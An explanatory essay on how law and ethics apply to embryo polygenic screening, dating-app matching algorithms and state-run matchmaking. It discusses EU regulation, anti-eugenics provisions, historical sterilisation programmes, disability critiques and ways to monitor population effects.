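The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about people's genes, sex lives and sexual orientation. A dating app that wanted to match users by DNA would normally need their explicit consent. Norway, which applies the same regulation, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, though showing someone a profile lower down the list probably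 does not count as one.

The EU's AI Act doesn't list dating recommendations as a high-risk use. It bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and it requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they aren't talking to a human. The Act therefore covers AI companions more directly than it covers dating-app rankings.

Embryo-grading software will probably face tougher rules, because EU law treats products that support conception as medical devices. If an outside body has to certify the software, the AI Act also classes it as high-risk. The developer must then manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties will apply from August 2027 at the earliest. They could lead developers to check whether their software favours male embryos, though the Act protects people from discrimination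 and that protection doesn't clearly extend to embryos. The duties don't require developers to check whether image grades correlate with polygenic scores.

Consumer law covers how dating platforms treat paying customers, but a company can comply fully and still influence who marries whom. In August 2025 Match Group, which owns Tinder, agreed to pay $14 million to settle US charges that included misleading advertising and obstacles to cancelling subscriptions.

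Anti-discrimination law comes closest to regulating who is paired with whom. The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its algorithm was giving people with darker skin or non-Dutch origins fewer chances of a match, because it had learned from other users' choices. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct this, and in 2023 the Institute answered that it had to. Such a correction might lead to more mixed couples and so slightly change the next generation, but the Institute's reason was fairness to current users.

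### Rules that mention the species or future generations

A few laws address effects beyond the people making the choice. Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code forbids anyone to harm the integrity of the human species and bans eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of people. The criminal penalty is up to 30 years in prison. But a couple choosing among their own embryos is not obviously organising the selection of people, and French law allows that choice for severe diseases.

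The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits eugenic practices, "in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The official explanations give sterilisation campaigns, forced pregnancy and compulsory ethnic marriage as examples, so the ban is aimed mainly at organised coercion.

International instruments on future generations vary in legal force:

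| Instrument | Relevant content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) | Describes the genome as, in a symbolic sense, the heritage of humanity | Not binding |
| UNESCO's Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations (1997) | Calls for protection of the human genome, with respect for human dignity and rights | Not binding |
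| Oviedo Convention (1997) | Bans interventions that aim to change the genome of descendants, and most sex selection | Binding on the states that ratified it |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations (2024) | Commits governments to consider the interests of people not yet born | Not binding |

The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, is the strongest of these. About 30 countries have ratified it, including France but not Britain or Germany. Its ban on heritable changes covers editing but not embryo selection, which leaves each embryo's DNA unchanged. Selection could therefore shift a country's average score without anyone breaking that rule. The UN declaration commits governments to long-term thinking in general but sets no rule on genetics or reproduction.

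Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics has proposed a more practical way to think about such effects. The Nuffield Foundation's *Heritable genome editing* describes a report in which the Council separately considered the people whom editing would affect directly, other members of society, and human beings in general. These groups would also be relevant to embryo selection, but none of the screening or dating rules described above requires anyone to estimate effects on human beings in general.

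ASRM's opinion mentions a possible loss of genetic diversity but does not estimate its size. At current rates the loss would be negligible, because most births involve no selection.

### Do small choices add up to a reason for control?

A common argument for stronger rules is that individual choices add up to a change in the population, and that this change affects future people, who can't consent to it. On this view, society should govern the combined effect of these choices as well as the choices themselves.

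Individual choices can add up to an effect on later generations if most of them favour the same traits, but at present rates of embryo screening the total effect is tiny. For dating platforms, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The effect would be much larger if a tenth of parents used laboratory-made eggs, which is a reason to prepare for that possibility.

Future people can't consent to genetic effects, but the same is true of almost everything one generation does, including its schools, pollution, national debts and ordinary choices of partner. Lack of consent therefore can't explain why genetic effects deserve special control. Anyone arguing for such control needs to show that these effects will leave future people worse off.

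The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes it hard to argue that embryo selection harms the resulting child. Suppose parents transfer embryo A instead of embryo B. The child from embryo A would not have been born if they had chosen B, so the choice has not made her worse off unless her life is so bad that it isn't worth living. The same applies to a child whose parents met only because of a dating app.

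Embryo selection can still leave other people worse off. If wealthy families select embryos for several generations and marry each other, a child from an unselected family may face tougher competition and more prejudice. D'Agostino notes that effects on the species remain unclear, while some families are already paying for a possible advantage. The clearest objection is therefore about inequality among people who would exist anyway. That inequality could arise long before the population average changes noticeably.

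Competition is also the best reason to consider total spending on screening. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies put pressure on parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Some advantages, such as being taller than one's classmates, disappear if everyone makes the same gain. If parents selected one American baby in ten from five embryos screened at Orchid's price of $2,500 per embryo, they would spend about $4.5 billion a year, not counting the IVF. To the extent that they were only buying an advantage over other children, their gains would come at other families' expense. This doesn't apply to avoiding disease, since one child's good health doesn't make another child ill.

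Even if the total causes some harm, the third step follows only if a government has a remedy that does less damage than the problem. It could ban misleading advertising or subsidise access without deciding what the population's genes should be. But to govern the total itself, it would need a target for the average or spread of a trait, and a way to make citizens' reproduction meet it.

### Reproductive freedom and state eugenics

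Governments have used sterilisation to try to shape the heredity of later generations. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law and later murdered disabled people on a vast scale. Among democracies, Sweden continued its programme until the 1970s and Japan kept its eugenic law until 1996. Japanese authorities sterilised about 25,000 people under that law, many without their consent, and Japan's Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in 2024.

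These programmes relied on poor science, but better science would not have justified them. Their central wrong was to override people's control of their own bodies and families for a supposed benefit to the population. Parents who choose freely among their own embryos keep that control, which is an important difference. Critics such as Turkheimer still see a connection, because both practices rank possible people by their expected genetic quality and because social pressure can limit parents' choice even when the law does not.

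The legal scholar John Robertson defended such choices in *Children of Choice* (1994). He argued that decisions about having children are so central to people's lives that the state should interfere only to prevent substantial harm. Courts have accepted parts of this view. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated a couple's right to respect for private and family life. Both partners carried the variant for cystic fibrosis, and Italy had denied them embryo testing even though its law would have let them end an affected pregnancy. Ishii notes that Italy and Germany once banned embryo testing entirely but now allow it for serious genetic disease.

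Reproductive freedom is a strong objection to controlling whom people marry or how many children they have, but a less decisive one to regulating embryo scores. A couple's right to avoid having a child with a fatal disease doesn't clearly include a right to a prediction of IQ, and a company has no right to exaggerate what it sells. People also need good information to choose freely, so the same argument gives some support to rules on testing and advertising.

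### Disability

Some disability scholars object to embryo selection even when nobody is coerced. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that prenatal testing lets a single trait stand for a whole person, because parents who want a child reject a particular one over that trait while knowing nothing else about it. People with the condition may also take the practice to mean that others would have preferred them not to be born.

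Defenders of selection reply that a preference about a future child's health is not a judgment about the worth of existing people. Most parents would want to spare a child a serious illness but would still love and respect someone who has it. This reply answers the charge that parents intend an insult, but not the concern that if screening became routine, people might begin to blame parents for having a disabled child or be less willing to pay for support.

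Polygenic screening changes the debate because every embryo has some genetic risk, so there is no distinct group of "affected" embryos to reject. But an overall health index ranks all embryos from best to worst, which might encourage genetic comparison more than testing for one disease does. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) warns that screening panels could create a hierarchy in which some diseases seem more worth avoiding than others.

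ASRM also fears that selection could reduce research funding and clinical experience for some conditions. This is plausible for a rare disease that screening nearly eliminates, as it did with Tay-Sachs. It is much less plausible for polygenic diseases at present rates of embryo selection. If parents of 1% of babies chose embryos with half the usual risk of schizophrenia, the number of future patients would fall by only 0.5%.

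British law already restricts choice in the opposite direction. If a clinic knows that an embryo has an abnormality carrying a significant risk of serious disability or illness, it may not prefer that embryo to one without the abnormality. Some deaf people have objected to this rule because they regard deafness as part of a culture and would welcome a deaf child. The rule shows that a law can limit parents' freedom for the sake of health without having any goal for the population.

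### Is there a duty to select?

In a 2001 article on what he called procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu went beyond defending parents' freedom and argued that they have a moral reason to choose the child, of those they could have, who is expected to have the best life. He applied this to intelligence as well as disease. If two embryos are alike except that one has a higher risk of asthma, and choosing between them has no drawbacks, it seems odd to pick the one with the higher risk. He did not think the state should enforce the choice.

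The argument is persuasive in that simple case, but real choices are usually more complicated. IVF has costs and risks, and an embryo with a lower risk of one disease may have a higher risk of another. People also disagree about what makes a life go best. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objected that the pursuit of control damages parents' openness to a child they did not design, which he considered an important part of parenthood.

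Ishii worries that parents who trust a score may neglect their child's upbringing, or that the child may resent efforts to make the prediction come true. There is little direct evidence for either. Ishii also suggests that, if countries eventually allow screening for serious late-onset diseases, parents should tell their children about it and let them see their own scores if they wish. This would let children, who could not consent to the selection, decide what happens to the information.

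Savulescu's principle concerns the child's own life. In 2013, Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder proposed a companion principle that parents also have some reason to choose a child whose existence will benefit others. This brings the wider population into the parents' decision without giving the state a role. But the principle is very hard to apply. Ishii cites a 2022 study linking higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease, which would mean that widespread selection for intelligence could lead to more cases. Neither parents nor anyone else can be expected to weigh such effects against the possible benefits of more inventors or doctors with much confidence.

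### State-run dating apps

A government that runs a matching service influences reproduction more directly than one that regulates private companies. In a cautionary case from Singapore, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew expressed alarm in 1983 that educated women were having too few children, partly because he believed intelligence was largely inherited. The next year the government set up a matchmaking agency for graduates. It also gave the children of some graduate mothers priority in school admissions, and offered cash to poorly educated women who agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. The school scheme was so unpopular that the government dropped it in 1985.

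There is still a qualified case for state-run dating apps. A commercial app loses two customers whenever it creates a lasting couple, while a public service does not depend on subscriptions. A public service can check identities and marital status against official records, as Tokyo's does, which should reduce fraud. It can also serve places with too few people for a private company to make money. Many governments already help people find jobs, and many people consider finding a partner at least as important.

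The main danger is that the state's goals will replace the user's. If the government judges the service by births, the service has a reason to favour young women or neglect people who don't want children. The state would also hold sensitive information about people's desires and rejections. The defence of such a service therefore holds only if joining is voluntary and doesn't affect benefits or taxes. The service must also give equal access to people who don't want children, publish its ranking criteria, and keep its data from other government departments. It must not rank people by education or health in the hope of improving the next generation.

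A service that met these conditions could be judged by whether its users found relationships they were happy with. Births would be a possible side effect. Tokyo's service has so far produced too few marriages to measurably affect the population's genes, so its genetic consequences are not a serious argument for or against it.

### Measuring without steering

Governments could learn much more about these technologies without influencing anyone's reproduction. The most useful first step would be for fertility clinics to report how many patients used polygenic scores, how many embryos each patient had, and whether they selected on disease risk or other traits. Britain's HFEA already keeps a register of treatments. Patients who obtained scores abroad would probably admit it only if the answer couldn't be used against them.

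For dating, national surveys could ask new parents how they met. Combined with existing data on education, the answers would show how many births follow online meetings and whether those parents are more alike than others, without any need for DNA. Platforms could give independent researchers the results of experiments they already run and aggregate figures on whom their rankings recommend.

Researchers could also track average polygenic scores from one birth cohort to another. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, the number of people needed in each cohort is about:

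2 × (2.8 ÷ change in SD)²

Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each cohort to detect a change of 0.03 SD, the Icelandic rate per generation, and about 157,000 to detect a change of 0.01 SD. Selecting 1,000 American babies a year would produce a change of 0.0002 SD, which would take nearly 400 million people per cohort to detect, more than the population of the United States. Counting selected births is therefore a far better early warning than looking for changes in DNA.

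These numbers also depend on random sampling. A small change in who volunteers for genetic studies could easily look like evolution. To find the cause of even a real change, researchers would need to know which parents had used a dating platform or embryo screening.

Researchers could answer the questions that matter most to families by following screened children and comparing their health and well-being with those of unscreened IVF children. This would need the parents' permission, and later the children's own. Researchers should agree in advance which outcomes to measure. Otherwise, a company with 20 scores could publicise only the one that happened to look best.

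Monitoring also has risks. Early eugenicists used statistics on family size to argue that the wrong people were having children, and a published fall in an education score could revive that argument. Statistical agencies could reduce the danger by publishing only national totals, alongside the much larger effects of schools and medicine, and by keeping individual scores from officials. A large change could then prompt an inquiry into its causes and who was being harmed, without committing the government to reversing it.
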